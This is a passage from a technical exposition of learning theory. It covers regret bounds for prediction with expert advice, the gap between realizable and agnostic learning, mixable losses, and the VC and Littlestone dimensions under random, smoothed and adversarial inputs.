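For large $N$ and $n$, no strategy can improve on this bound. Suppose the outcomes are fair coin tosses and each expert guesses by tossing its own coin. Every forecaster then makes $n/2$ errors on average. Each expert's number of errors has a standard deviation of $\sqrt n/2$, and the best of $N$ experts does about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations better than average, so it leads by about $\sqrt{n\ln N/2}$ errors. With 100 experts the lead is closer to 2.5 standard deviations, or 125 errors in 10,000 rounds, so the smallest worst-case regret is between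 125 and the upper bound of 152.

These data are i.i.d., so random data can be as hard as data chosen by an opponent. However, the luckiest expert is chosen in hindsight, and the regret here would be zero against the expert with the smallest expected loss. The regret against that expert can also be large if its edge $\Delta$ over the others, in expected errors per round, is too small to detect in $n$ rounds. Mourtada and Gaïffas (2018), in *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime*, prove that the regret is then of order $\ln N/\Delta$ for any algorithm, which is of order $\sqrt{n\ln N}$ when $\Delta$ is about $\sqrt{\ln N/n}$. So when we count errors, the misspecified and individual-sequence regrets have the same order, and the jump in regret occurs between the realizable and misspecified settings, when the class no longer contains a perfect expert.

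### Sample sizes for a batch learner

The same jump appears in batch learning. Suppose a learner chooses one of $N$ hypotheses from $n$ training examples. If some hypothesis is perfect, the learner can pick any that fits all the examples. A hypothesis with error above $\epsilon$ fits them all with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^n\le e^{-\epsilon n}$, so the chance that any such hypothesis survives is at most $Ne^{-\epsilon n}$. This is at most $\delta$ when

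$$n\ge\frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{\epsilon}.$$

If no hypothesis is perfect, the learner can pick the one with the fewest training errors. Krishnamurthy (2017), in *Agnostic Learning and Bias-Complexity tradeoffs*, proves that its error exceeds the best hypothesis's by at most $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, when

$$n\ge\frac{2\ln(2N/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

The proof for the misspecified setting applies Hoeffding's inequality to each hypothesis to show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, all $N$ training errors are within $\epsilon/2$ of the true errors. With 100 hypotheses, $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, the sample sizes are 761 in the realizable setting and about 166,000 in the misspecified setting.

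The difference comes from the variance of the *excess loss*, which is one hypothesis's loss minus the best one's. If this variance is $V$, telling apart two hypotheses whose error rates differ by $\epsilon$ takes about $V/\epsilon^2$ examples. If the best hypothesis is perfect, the losses differ only when the other hypothesis errs, which has probability $\epsilon$, so $V$ is about $\epsilon$ and about $1/\epsilon$ examples are enough. If the hypotheses instead have error rates of 0.40 and 0.41 and err independently, their losses differ on 48 percent of examples, so $V$ is about 0.48 and it takes about 19,000 examples for the better one's lead to reach two standard deviations.

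When the best hypothesis has a small error $L^*$, the excess error is of order $\sqrt{L^*\ln N/n}+\ln N/n$, like the online regret. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) proves a bound of this form for infinite classes, with the VC dimension in place of $\ln N$, and the bound matches known lower bounds up to a constant. The constant in the upper bound is 700 million, so the bound describes how the error scales but can't be used to choose a practical sample size. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, had shown that picking the hypothesis with the fewest training errors falls short of this optimum by a factor of order $\sqrt{\ln(1/L^*)}$, and that the same is true of any learner that must output a hypothesis from the class.

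An imperfect class can also make computation harder. Balcan and Haghtalab (2020), in *Noise in Classification*, discuss rules that separate two kinds of points with a plane. If some plane separates the training points perfectly, linear programming finds one quickly. But if the best plane misclassifies a tiny fraction of the points, finding any plane that does appreciably better than guessing is NP-hard in the worst case, even with unlimited data.

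### Why log-loss avoids the jump

Vovk found the property that keeps regret small on every sequence. Give expert $i$ the weight $v_i$ proportional to $e^{-\eta L_i}$, as in Hedge. A loss $\ell$ is *$\eta$-mixable* if, whatever the experts' forecasts $p_i$ and weights, some single forecast $p$ satisfies

$$\ell(p,y)\le-\frac1\eta\ln\sum_i v_i\,e^{-\eta\,\ell(p_i,y)}\qquad\text{for every outcome }y.$$

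Summing the right-hand side over the rounds gives $-\frac1\eta\ln\frac1N\sum_ie^{-\eta L_i}$, which is at most $L^*+\frac{\ln N}\eta$. The regret is therefore at most $\ln N/\eta$ for every $n$. For log-loss, $\eta=1$ and $e^{-\ell}$ is the probability the expert gave to the outcome, so the Bayesian mixture satisfies the condition with equality. The argument is then the earlier two-line proof for individual sequences.

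Haussler and colleagues calculate the best constants for several losses:

| Loss | Loss of forecast $p$ if the answer is yes | Regret bound | Bound for $N=100$, $n=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | $-\ln p$ | $\ln N$ | 4.6 |
| Hellinger | $1-\sqrt p$ | $0.71\ln N$ | 3.3 |
| Square | $(1-p)^2$ | $0.5\ln N$ | 2.3 |
| Absolute | $1-p$ | $\sqrt{n\ln N/2}$ | 152 |

The absolute loss of a forecast $p$ is the probability of error for someone who guesses yes with probability $p$, so the total loss is the expected number of errors from randomized guesses. Unlike the others, this loss has no curvature. If one expert forecasts 0 and another 1, a forecast of 1/2 has an absolute loss of 1/2 whichever happens, which equals the average of the experts' losses. Its square loss is 1/4, half of the experts' average. This reduction offsets the extra loss from not knowing which expert is best.

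The lower-bound argument shows the same effect. Let the outcomes be fair coin tosses, and let each expert forecast $\frac12+a$ or $\frac12-a$ at random in every round. Under square loss, a forecast of 1/2 has a loss of exactly 1/4 per round. An expert's loss averages $\frac14+a^2$ with a standard deviation of $a$. The luckiest of $N$ experts therefore beats the forecaster by about

$$a\sqrt{2n\ln N}-na^2,$$

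which is at most $\frac12\ln N$, the bound in the table. Moving away from 1/2 gives experts a chance to be lucky but also increases their average loss. Under absolute loss, every forecast is equally good for a fair coin, so the second term vanishes and the experts can take $a=\frac12$. Haussler and colleagues prove in general that if two different forecasts are both best for the same coin, the worst-case regret is at least of order $\sqrt{n\ln N}$. *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* (2014) cites Vovk's converse, that regret can be independent of $n$ only if the loss is mixable.

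Averaging these forecasts over the rounds, as in the previous section, gives a batch learner an excess loss of order $\ln N/n$ under log-loss or square loss, even when every model is wrong. This guarantee requires that the learner be free to forecast outside the class. If the class contains only the constant forecasts 0 and 1 and the learner must choose one of them, the total square loss is the number of errors, and the learner gets only the slow rate.

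### From good probabilities to few errors

Suppose the data come from a source $P$ and a forecaster guesses whichever outcome is more likely under a strategy $Q$. In each round, the forecaster's expected number of extra errors, compared with someone who knows $P$, is at most the sum of the absolute differences between the two forecasts. By Pinsker's inequality, the expected total over $n$ rounds is then at most $\sqrt{2n\,D(P\|Q)}$, which is Merhav and Feder's bound, with the divergence in nats. If $P$ is one of 100 models and $Q$ is their uniform mixture, the divergence is at most about 4.6 nats, so the forecaster makes at most about 303 extra errors on average in 10,000 rounds.

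The bound grows like $\sqrt n$ even though the source is in the class, and in general this can't be avoided. In the example where one of $N$ experts has an undetectable edge, we can make a class of $N$ probability models, one for each expert who might have it. The source then belongs to the class, but the regret is still of order $\sqrt{n\ln N}$. Having the right probability model in the class is therefore enough for small log-loss regret but not for small regret in errors.

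Frey, Manton and Zhu (2026), in *Online Prediction of Stochastic Sequences with High Probability Regret Bounds*, ask how large the regret can be on an unlucky run. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret per round is less than

$$2\sqrt{\frac{D(P\|Q)}{n\,\delta}}+2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}n}$$

for losses between 0 and 1. With the same 100 models and 10,000 rounds, this is 0.25 for $\delta=0.05$, compared with 0.03 for the bound on the average. For $\delta=0.001$ it is more than 1, which any forecaster can guarantee. They also prove that no smaller power of $1/\delta$ works for every $P$ and $Q$, using a problem where the regret is usually zero but occasionally close to 1 per round.

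A uniform mixture over $N$ models that include the source does better, because its probability for every sequence is at least $1/N$ times the true one. Let $h_t$ be the sum of squared differences between the square roots of the two forecasts in round $t$. Given the past, the expected value of $\sqrt{Q/P}$ for one outcome is $1-h_t/2$, which is at most $e^{-h_t/2}$. Multiplying over the rounds gives

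$$\mathbb E_P\Big[\sqrt{Q(Y^n)/P(Y^n)}\;e^{\frac12\sum_t h_t}\Big]\le1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\mathbb E_P\Big[e^{\frac12\sum_t h_t}\Big]\le\sqrt N.$$

By Markov's inequality, $\sum_t h_t$ is at most $\ln N+2\ln(1/\delta)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Since the absolute differences in round $t$ add up to at most $2\sqrt{h_t}$, $\sum_t h_t$ can replace the divergence in the first part of Frey and colleagues' proof. The regret per round is then at most 0.12 for $\delta=0.05$ and 0.17 for $\delta=0.001$.

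### Fast rates without a perfect hypothesis

A perfect hypothesis helps because it keeps the variance of the excess loss small. Weaker assumptions about the data can do the same. The *Bernstein condition* requires that, for every hypothesis $f$ in the class and the best one $f^*$,

$$\mathbb E\big[(\ell_f-\ell_{f^*})^2\big]\le B\,\big(\mathbb E[\ell_f-\ell_{f^*}]\big)^{\beta}$$

for some constant $B$ and some $\beta$ between 0 and 1 (a different $\beta$ from the weighting factor above). van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning*, explain that the excess error then shrinks like $n^{-1/(2-\beta)}$. At $n=10{,}000$, leaving constants aside, this is 0.01 for $\beta=0$, 0.002 for $\beta=\frac12$ and 0.0001 for $\beta=1$.

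Suppose a rule in the class produces the labels, and each label is then flipped with probability 0.1. No rule has an error below 0.1. If another rule disagrees with the true one on a fraction $D$ of inputs, its error is higher by $0.8D$, because on those inputs it is wrong nine times in ten and the true rule is wrong one time in ten. The condition holds with $\beta=1$ and $B=1.25$, so the learner needs only slightly more data than in the noiseless case. If the flip probability is 0.49, $B$ rises to 50.

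Labels can also come from a fixed, noiseless rule outside the class, in which case a learner can memorize the labels it has seen. Suppose any two hypotheses in the class differ on at most $K$ inputs. An online learner that repeats the remembered label on inputs it has seen and follows one fixed hypothesis on new ones makes at most $K$ more errors than the best hypothesis, over any number of rounds. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a class of fixed VC dimension, about $K^{1/3}/\epsilon$ examples suffice for a batch learner, up to logarithmic factors, and that some classes require this many. When $K$ is infinite, the sample size is of order $1/\epsilon^2$ again.

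Van Erven and colleagues trace most such results to one inequality, the *central condition*:

$$\mathbb E\big[e^{\eta(\ell_{f^*}-\ell_f)}\big]\le1\qquad\text{for every }f\text{ in the class}.$$

For log-loss with $\eta=1$, the left-hand side is the expected ratio of the two models' probabilities, which is at most 1 if $f^*$ is the true source. The condition also holds if the class contains all averages of its members, even when every member is wrong. For Gaussian models with unit variance and a Gaussian source of variance $V$, it holds for $\eta$ up to $1/V$, the learning rate that gave the tempered posterior the right width earlier.

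A version of the condition for learners who may forecast outside the class reduces to Vovk's mixability when the data class contains every distribution. Fast rates can therefore come from the loss alone, as with log-loss, or from combining a restricted data class with a loss such as one that counts errors.

### One algorithm for random and adversarial data

A forecaster may not know whether the losses will be i.i.d. or chosen by an opponent. The simplest strategy is to *follow the leader*, the expert with the smallest loss so far. If the experts' losses are i.i.d. and the best expert's expected loss is lower than the others' by at least $\Delta$, the strategy's regret stays below a constant for any number of rounds $n$. But an opponent can make two experts take turns leading, with the current leader always wrong, and the regret is then about $n/2$.

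Hedge protects against this, but the choice of learning rate matters. Suppose one of 100 experts is always right and the other 99 are always wrong. With the fixed rate for 10,000 rounds, about 0.06, Hedge makes about 76 errors before its weight has moved to the right expert. Mourtada and Gaïffas analyze the version with the rate $2\sqrt{\ln N/t}$ in round $t$, which makes between two and three errors in this example. Its regret is at most $\sqrt{n\ln N}$ on any sequence, and for i.i.d. losses with a gap $\Delta$ it is at most

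$$\frac{4\ln N+25}\Delta.$$

The proof divides the rounds into two phases. For about $\ln N/\Delta^2$ rounds, another expert can be ahead of the best one by chance, and the worst-case bound for that many rounds is of order $\ln N/\Delta$. After that the best expert leads clearly, the others' weights shrink quickly, and the remaining regret is small. With 100 experts and $\Delta=0.1$, the proof gives a bound of 434, which is smaller than the worst-case bound only after about 41,000 rounds. At a million rounds the worst-case bound is 2,146.

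This adaptation increases the worst-case bound by a factor of only $\sqrt2$ over the one for a fixed rate, and the forecaster doesn't need to know $n$ or $\Delta$. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, 2013) describes an algorithm called FlipFlop, which alternates between following the leader and a form of Hedge. Its regret is within a constant factor of the regret from following the leader, and it keeps a worst-case guarantee.

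The gap $\Delta$ isn't always a good measure of difficulty. If some experts nearly copy the best one, the gap is tiny, but the noise in comparing their losses with the best expert's is also tiny. Mourtada and Gaïffas show that Hedge with the decreasing learning rate can have regret of order $\sqrt{n\ln N}$ on data that satisfy the Bernstein condition with $\beta=1$ and $B=1$. Algorithms whose guarantees depend on the squared differences between the forecaster's losses and an expert's have regret of order $\ln N$ on the same data.

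Data can also be partly random. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (2020) lets an opponent alter i.i.d. losses by a total amount $C$. A variant of Hedge with a decreasing rate has regret of order $\ln N/\Delta+C$, without advance knowledge of $C$. Bilodeau, Negrea and Roy (2020), in *Relaxing the I.I.D. Assumption*, let the source change from round to round within a fixed set. If $N_0$ experts could be the best on some round, and the others are always worse by at least $\Delta_0$, the smallest worst-case regret is of order

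$$\sqrt{n\ln N_0}+\frac{\ln N}{\Delta_0}.$$

When $N_0=1$, only the second term remains, as for i.i.d. losses with a gap, and when $N_0=N$, the order matches the worst case. For 100 experts, $N_0=2$ and a million rounds, the square-root term is 833 instead of 2,146. Hedge with the standard decreasing learning rate doesn't get this improvement when $N_0$ is 2 or more. Bilodeau and colleagues get it by lowering the rate as the weights concentrate on fewer experts.

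All of these bounds assume that losses lie in a known range, which is itself an assumption about the data. *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate* (Moulin, 2025) replaces the range with a bound $\theta$ on the average squared loss. The regret is then of order $\sqrt{\theta n\ln N}$ in the worst case and $\theta\ln(Nn)/\Delta$ for i.i.d. losses with a gap $\Delta$. Earlier adaptive algorithms had an extra regret term equal to the largest loss, which can be as large as $\sqrt{Nn}$ under this assumption. *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses* (Shibukawa and Ito, 2026) allows more extreme losses by bounding only the average of the loss raised to a power between 1 and 2. For the power 1.5, the worst-case regret grows like $n^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt n$. One of the paper's algorithms is near-optimal on both adversarial and easier data without needing the power or the bound as input.

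When a learner gets less feedback, adapting to both settings can raise its error rate. In *best-arm identification*, a learner tries one option per round, sees only that option's reward, and names the best option at the end. *Best of both worlds* (2026) proves that no learner can have the optimal error rate for both random and adversarial rewards. When rewards are adversarial, the learner has to choose options at random and correct for how often it tried each. These corrected estimates have a higher variance than the simple averages that are best for random rewards.

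## How much depends on who chooses the inputs?

In many prediction problems, each outcome, which learning theorists call a *label*, comes with an input. For example, a doctor predicts a diagnosis from a test result. Assumptions about the data then have to cover both the labels and the inputs. The realizable setting assumes that some hypothesis in the class fits every label, but it leaves open where the inputs come from. For some classes, how the inputs are chosen matters more than whether a perfect hypothesis exists.

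The standard example is the class of threshold rules on numbers between 0 and 1. Each rule assigns the label 1 to inputs above its threshold and 0 to the rest.

### Finding a threshold

Suppose some threshold fits every label. After a few rounds, the learner knows that the threshold lies in the gap between the largest input labeled 0 and the smallest labeled 1, so only inputs in this gap have uncertain labels.

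If the inputs are i.i.d., the gap shrinks quickly. As in the leave-one-out problem, at most two of the first $t$ inputs have labels that the other labeled inputs do not determine. Each of the $t$ inputs is equally likely to have come last, so the newest one lands in the gap with probability at most $2/t$. A learner who guesses at random there therefore errs with probability at most $1/t$. This bound holds for any distribution of the inputs, and summing it over a thousand rounds gives at most about 7.5 expected errors.

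If an adversary chooses the inputs, it can make a deterministic learner err in every round. It starts with the input 1/2 and announces the opposite of whatever label the learner predicts. If the announced label is 0, the threshold is in the upper half and the next input is 3/4. If it is 1, the next input is 1/4. The adversary keeps choosing the midpoint of the remaining interval. Randomizing can at best halve the learner's expected number of errors, because the adversary can toss a fair coin for each label, and then any learner errs half the time on average. The sequence is still realizable, because after $n$ rounds an interval of length $2^{-n}$ contains thresholds that fit every label.

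Feder and Polyanskiy mention this class to show how much regret can differ between i.i.d. and worst-case data once there are inputs. They give the worst-case regret under log-loss as infinite. Over $n$ rounds it is $n$ bits, the loss of a forecaster who always predicts 1/2.

To keep forcing errors, the adversary needs inputs of unlimited precision. With only a million possible inputs, it runs out of midpoints after 19 errors. It also needs the learner not to know the inputs in advance. Thresholds can label a thousand known inputs in only 1,001 ways, so the halving algorithm over these labelings makes at most 9 errors. In the midpoint sequence, a learner that knows the next input can work out the current label, since 3/4 follows 1/2 only if the label of 1/2 was 0.

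### The VC and Littlestone dimensions

The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that a class can label in every possible way. For thresholds it is 1, because they can give a single input either label, but no threshold can label the smaller of two inputs 1 and the larger 0.

A class of VC dimension $d$ can label $n$ inputs in at most $\sum_{i\le d}\binom ni$ ways, which for $d=1$ is $n+1$. *Online Universal Learning from Information-theoretic Perspective* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2026) proves this result, known as Sauer's lemma, by setting the last input aside. The number of labelings of the other $n-1$ inputs is at most the bound for $(n-1,d)$. Some of these labelings extend to the last input in both ways, so they count twice. The labelings that count twice have VC dimension at most $d-1$, because if they included every labeling of some $d$ inputs, the class could label those $d$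 inputs and the last one in every way. Adding the bounds for $(n-1,d)$ and $(n-1,d-1)$ gives the bound for $(n,d)$ by Pascal's rule.

The VC dimension is defined using fixed sets of inputs, whereas the *Littlestone dimension*, written $d_L$ here, allows each input to depend on the earlier labels. These inputs form a binary tree, with an input at every branching point and one branch for each label, 0 or 1. A class *shatters* the tree if, for every path from the root to a leaf, some hypothesis gives exactly the labels on that path. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree that the class shatters. For thresholds, the midpoints form such a tree at any depth, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite even though the VC dimension is 1.

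Infinite classes can also have a small Littlestone dimension. One example is the class on which pNML fails, where each hypothesis labels a single input 1 and all others 0. A learner who predicts 0 until the first label 1 appears makes at most one error, and $d_L=1$.

Littlestone proved in 1988 that the best deterministic learner makes exactly $d_L$ errors in the worst case, if some hypothesis makes no errors. An adversary can force $d_L$ errors by walking down a shattered tree. The learner's best strategy, the *Standard Optimal Algorithm*, keeps the hypotheses that fit all labels so far. For each new input, it groups them by the label they predict and predicts the label of the group with the larger Littlestone dimension. Every error reduces the dimension of the remaining set by at least one, because if both groups had the same dimension as the whole set, joining their trees below the new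 input would give a deeper shattered tree.

*Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) gives the corresponding exact value for randomized learners. It is half the largest average depth of a shattered tree, averaged over paths that take either branch with equal probability at each node. The tree need not be complete. With two hypotheses that disagree everywhere, the average depth is 1, so the best learner makes half an error on average. For the class of single special inputs, the tree continues only after a label 0, so its average depth is $1+\frac12+\frac14+\dots=2$. The value is therefore one error, the same as without randomizing.

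### When no hypothesis is perfect

The table gives the smallest worst-case excess error rate over the best hypothesis, up to constant factors, for $n$ training examples in the i.i.d. row and $n$ rounds in the adversarial row:

| Inputs | Some hypothesis is perfect | No hypothesis is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| i.i.d. | $d/n$ | $\sqrt{d/n}$ |
| Adversarial | $d_L/n$ | $\sqrt{d_L/n}$ |

In the i.i.d. row, each input and its label are drawn together from one unknown distribution. The source of the inputs determines which dimension applies, and whether a perfect hypothesis exists determines the exponent in the rate. If $d=10$ and $n=10{,}000$, the excess error under i.i.d. data is of order 0.001 with a perfect hypothesis and 0.03 without one. The adversarial row gives no guarantee for thresholds. These are minimax rates, and some classes are easier to learn in particular cells.

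The adversarial entry without a perfect hypothesis was the last to be settled. Hedge can't give a weight to every hypothesis in an infinite class, so *Agnostic Online Learning* (Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, 2009) replaced the hypotheses with a finite list of experts. There is one expert for every set of at most $d_L$ rounds. Each expert runs the Standard Optimal Algorithm but predicts the opposite label in its chosen rounds, and after every round it updates as if its own prediction were correct.

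This is enough because, if any hypothesis in the class had produced all the labels, the Standard Optimal Algorithm would err in at most $d_L$ rounds, and the expert that flips the algorithm's predictions in those rounds would agree with the hypothesis throughout. For the class of single special inputs, one expert always predicts 0, and each of the others predicts 0 until a particular round and then 1 whenever that round's input appears. The learner does not need to know the inputs beforehand.

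There are at most $(en/d_L)^{d_L}$ experts, so Hedge has regret of order $\sqrt{d_L\,n\log n}$. With 10,000 rounds and $d_L=1$, there are 10,001 experts and the regret is at most 215 errors.

Ben-David and colleagues also prove that no learner can guarantee fewer than $\sqrt{d_L n/8}$ excess errors, which is 35 in this case. Their adversary follows a path down a shattered tree of depth $d_L$, presenting each input for $n/d_L$ rounds in a row and choosing every label by coin toss. After each block of rounds, the path follows the majority label. Some hypothesis predicts the majority label in every block, so on average it errs in fewer than half the rounds, while any learner errs in half of them.

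Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification*, removed the factor $\sqrt{\log n}$ from the upper bound, so the regret is of order $\sqrt{d_L n}$. They did this by studying whether a small sample can represent a stream chosen by an adversary. The adversary produces the items one at a time and learns after each one whether the sampler kept it.

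An adversary who sees which items a random sampler keeps can make the sample unrepresentative for thresholds. After each item the sampler keeps, the adversary chooses only larger numbers, and after each item the sampler discards, only smaller ones. Every number in the sample is then smaller than every number outside it. If the sampler keeps 100 of 10,000 items, some threshold has the whole sample below it but only 1 percent of the stream. Alon and colleagues prove that random sampling succeeds against such adversaries exactly for the classes with finite Littlestone dimension, and that the same quantity bounds both the sampling error and the regret in online prediction.

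The table's two columns are the ends of one scale. Filmus and colleagues show that if the best hypothesis makes $L^*$ mistakes, the smallest regret for a randomized learner is of order $\sqrt{L^*d_L}+d_L$. This has the same form as the bound for finite classes in the previous section, with $d_L$ in place of $\ln N$.

Random noise in the labels is much less harmful than arbitrary errors. Suppose a hypothesis in the class gives the true labels, and chance flips each one with probability at most $\gamma<\frac12$ before the learner sees it. Ben-David and colleagues show that the learner's expected number of errors against the true labels is at most

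$$\frac{d_L\ln n}{1-2\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

With $d_L=1$, $\gamma=\frac14$ and 10,000 rounds, this is 69 errors, even though random noise flips about 2,500 of the labels. The adversary still chooses the inputs. The factor $\ln n$ is necessary for some classes, including the class of functions that each single out one input, where a learner errs only once if the labels are noiseless.

### Turning a realizable learner into an agnostic one

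The experts of Ben-David and colleagues run a learner designed for the realizable setting on imagined labels. Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2021), in *Realizable Learning is All You Need*, use the same idea for batch learning with i.i.d. data. Given any learner that works when some hypothesis is perfect, they build an agnostic one in three steps:

1. Draw some inputs without labels, and a separate set of labelled examples.
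2. Run the realizable learner on the unlabelled inputs once for every labeling that the class can produce, and collect the results.
3. Choose the result with the fewest errors on the labelled examples.

The best hypothesis $h^*$ may be wrong about many labels, but one of the labelings in step 2 is the one that $h^*$ gives. On that labeling $h^*$ is perfect, so the realizable learner returns a rule that very likely disagrees with $h^*$ on at most a fraction $\epsilon/2$ of inputs. The rule's error is then at most $\epsilon/2$ above that of $h^*$. Choosing among the collected rules is a problem with finitely many hypotheses, which the previous section covered.

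With thresholds and 1,000 unlabelled inputs, step 2 produces 1,001 rules. With probability about 0.9999, at least one of them is within 0.01 of the best threshold. By the finite-class bound, about 212,000 labelled examples are enough to choose, with probability 95 percent, a rule within 0.01 of the best of the 1,001. The agnostic setting needs more labelled examples only because of step 3, where the sample size is proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$ instead of $1/\epsilon$.

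Older proofs of the link between the two settings relied on *uniform convergence*, which requires a sample to estimate the error of every hypothesis accurately at the same time. The reduction doesn't need this. Hopkins and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Benedek and Itai. The inputs are uniform on $[0,1]$. One hypothesis labels everything 1, and each of the others labels some finite set of inputs 1 and the rest 0. In the realizable case, a single example shows whether the labels are all 1 or, with probability one, all 0. Uniform convergence fails because, for any sample, the hypothesis that labels only the sampled inputs 1 agrees with the all-1 rule on the sample but disagrees with it almost everywhere else. The reduction needs just one unlabelled input, and then compares the all-0 and all-1 rules on the labelled examples.

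The reduction is inefficient because it runs the learner on every possible labeling. Some loss of efficiency is unavoidable for classes such as the separating planes discussed earlier, where agnostic learning is NP-hard. The reduction can also fail when labels can take infinitely many values. Suppose the labels are real numbers whose distant decimal places encode which rule produced them. One exact label then identifies the rule, but a tiny amount of noise destroys that information, so the class is learnable only in the realizable setting.

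### Between random and adversarial inputs

The midpoint adversary has to place inputs with extreme precision. Requiring a margin is one way to prevent this. If every input is at least 0.001 from the threshold, the adversary can force only 8 errors. For rules that separate points in a ball of radius 1 with a plane through its centre, Ben-David and colleagues bound the number of errors by $1/\mu^2$ for a margin of $\mu$, in any number of dimensions. A margin of 0.1 therefore allows at most 100 errors.

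A *smoothed adversary* instead chooses a distribution for each input after seeing the earlier rounds, but that distribution can't give any region more than $1/\sigma$ times its probability under a fixed reference distribution. If the reference distribution is uniform, $\sigma=1$ forces the adversary to draw every input uniformly, and the constraint disappears as $\sigma$ approaches 0.

With $\sigma=0.01$ and 10,000 rounds, a learner can predict almost as well as follows when some threshold is perfect. It tracks the gap where that threshold could still lie and predicts the label that would leave the longer part of the gap. Each error at least halves the gap, so after 20 errors it is shorter than one millionth. Each later input then lands in the gap with probability at most 1 in 10,000, which adds at most one more error on average. The expected number of errors is therefore at most 21, and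 in general at most about $\log_2(n/\sigma)+1$ over $n$ rounds.

If no threshold is perfect, the learner can run Hedge on a million evenly spaced thresholds. Its regret against the best of these is at most 263 errors. The best of all thresholds lies between two neighbouring ones, and on average fewer than ten inputs land in any one gap. Smoothing therefore makes thresholds learnable again, but the difference between the realizable and agnostic settings remains. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty proved that the regret for any class of VC dimension $d$ is of order $\sqrt{dn\log(1/\sigma)}$, apart from factors logarithmic in $n$.

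Another intermediate setting has i.i.d. inputs from an unknown distribution and arbitrary labels, which an adversary may choose after seeing all the inputs. Lazaric and Munos showed in 2009 that the regret, counted in errors, is at most of order $\sqrt{dn\log n}$, where $d$ is the VC dimension. This is close to the rate for fully i.i.d. data, so random inputs are enough for the VC dimension to control the regret again.

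Wu, Heidari and colleagues (2023), in *Expected Worst Case Regret via Stochastic Sequential Covering*, extended the analysis to log-loss. They considered classes in which a rule of VC dimension $d$ sorts the inputs into two groups, each with its own probability of the label 1. If the inputs are i.i.d. and some rule makes no errors, a learner errs only about $d\log n$ times. Creating one expert for each possible pattern of errors gives a list whose size has a logarithm of order $d\log^2n$. Under log-loss, the regret against a finite list is at most the logarithm of its size, so the regret is at most of order $d\log^2n$. The earlier bound was of order $\sqrt{dn}$. For $d=1$ and a million rounds, ignoring constants, the bound falls from 1,000 to 191 nats.

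For plain thresholds we can see the logarithmic growth directly. A forecaster gives probability 1/2 to inputs in the gap and is certain about all others. Labels that no threshold fits give every threshold infinite loss, so they don't matter. The regret in bits is then the number of inputs that land in the gap. For a threshold fixed beforehand, this averages at most 14 over a thousand rounds. An adversary who picks the threshold after seeing the inputs can raise it to the height of a binary search tree built from the random inputs, which is about $4.3\ln n$ for large $n$ and averages less than 30 for a thousand inputs.

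Choosing the comparator after the inputs can make a much bigger difference. Wu and colleagues consider $n$ inputs drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$ and hypotheses that label at most $n$ points 1 and all others 0. A learner who always predicts 0 has zero regret against any hypothesis fixed in advance, because the inputs almost surely miss the points that the hypothesis labels 1. If the comparator can depend on the inputs, some hypothesis fits any sequence of labels. Every learner then has an expected regret of $n/2$ errors when the labels are fair coin tosses.

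### Log-loss with inputs chosen by an adversary

In the realizable section, the logarithm of the number of KL balls needed to cover a class determined how fast its regret grew. With inputs, an ordinary cover lists the forecasts that the class can make on a fixed sequence of inputs, which isn't enough when the next input depends on earlier labels. Bilodeau, Foster and Roy's *Tight Bounds on Minimax Regret under Logarithmic Loss via Self-Concordance* (2020) uses *sequential covers*, whose members make forecasts on a tree of inputs. For thresholds, $n+1$ label sequences form an exact cover on a fixed list of $n$ inputs, but an exact cover on the midpoint tree needs $2^n$ members, because each member predicts every label correctly along only one path.

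Even sequential covers don't determine the regret if they measure closeness by the difference between probabilities. Suppose forecasts depend on an input in $[0,1]$ and have slope at most 1. The class of forecasts that stay between 1/4 and 3/4 needs a cover of about the same size as the class that stays between 0 and 1/2. To compare their regrets, divide the inputs into cells of width $\alpha$, and let each forecast be with or without a bump of height about $\alpha$ in each cell. With $n$ evenly spread inputs, each cell gets $n\alpha$ labels. Near probability 1/2, detecting a bump takes about $1/\alpha^2$ labels, so the forecaster has to learn bumps down to a width of about $n^{-1/3}$. Near probability 0, it takes only about $1/\alpha$ labels, so the forecaster has to learn bumps down to a width of about $n^{-1/2}$.

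Each bump that the data can reveal adds about one nat of regret, so the regret is of order $n^{1/3}$ for the first class and $n^{1/2}$ for the second. At a million rounds, these are 100 and 1,000 nats, ignoring constants. Bilodeau, Foster and Roy prove that if the logarithm of the cover size grows like $\alpha^{-p}$, the regret is at most of order $n^{p/(p+1)}$, and that some classes reach this rate. Because other classes with covers of the same size have smaller regret, no formula based on cover size alone can be exact for every class.

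Jia, Polyanskiy and Rakhlin's *On the Minimax Regret of Sequential Probability Assignment via Square-Root Entropy* (2025) instead measures closeness by the difference between the square roots of probabilities. On this scale, 0 and 0.0001 are 0.01 apart, while 0.5 and 0.5001 are 0.00007 apart. The class that reaches 0 needs a cover whose logarithm is of order $\varepsilon^{-2}$ rather than $\varepsilon^{-1}$. With this measure, the formula $n^{\alpha/(\alpha+2)}$ from the realizable section, where the cover's logarithm is of order $\varepsilon^{-\alpha}$, gives the right rate for both classes. The paper proves upper and lower bounds on the regret in terms of these covers.

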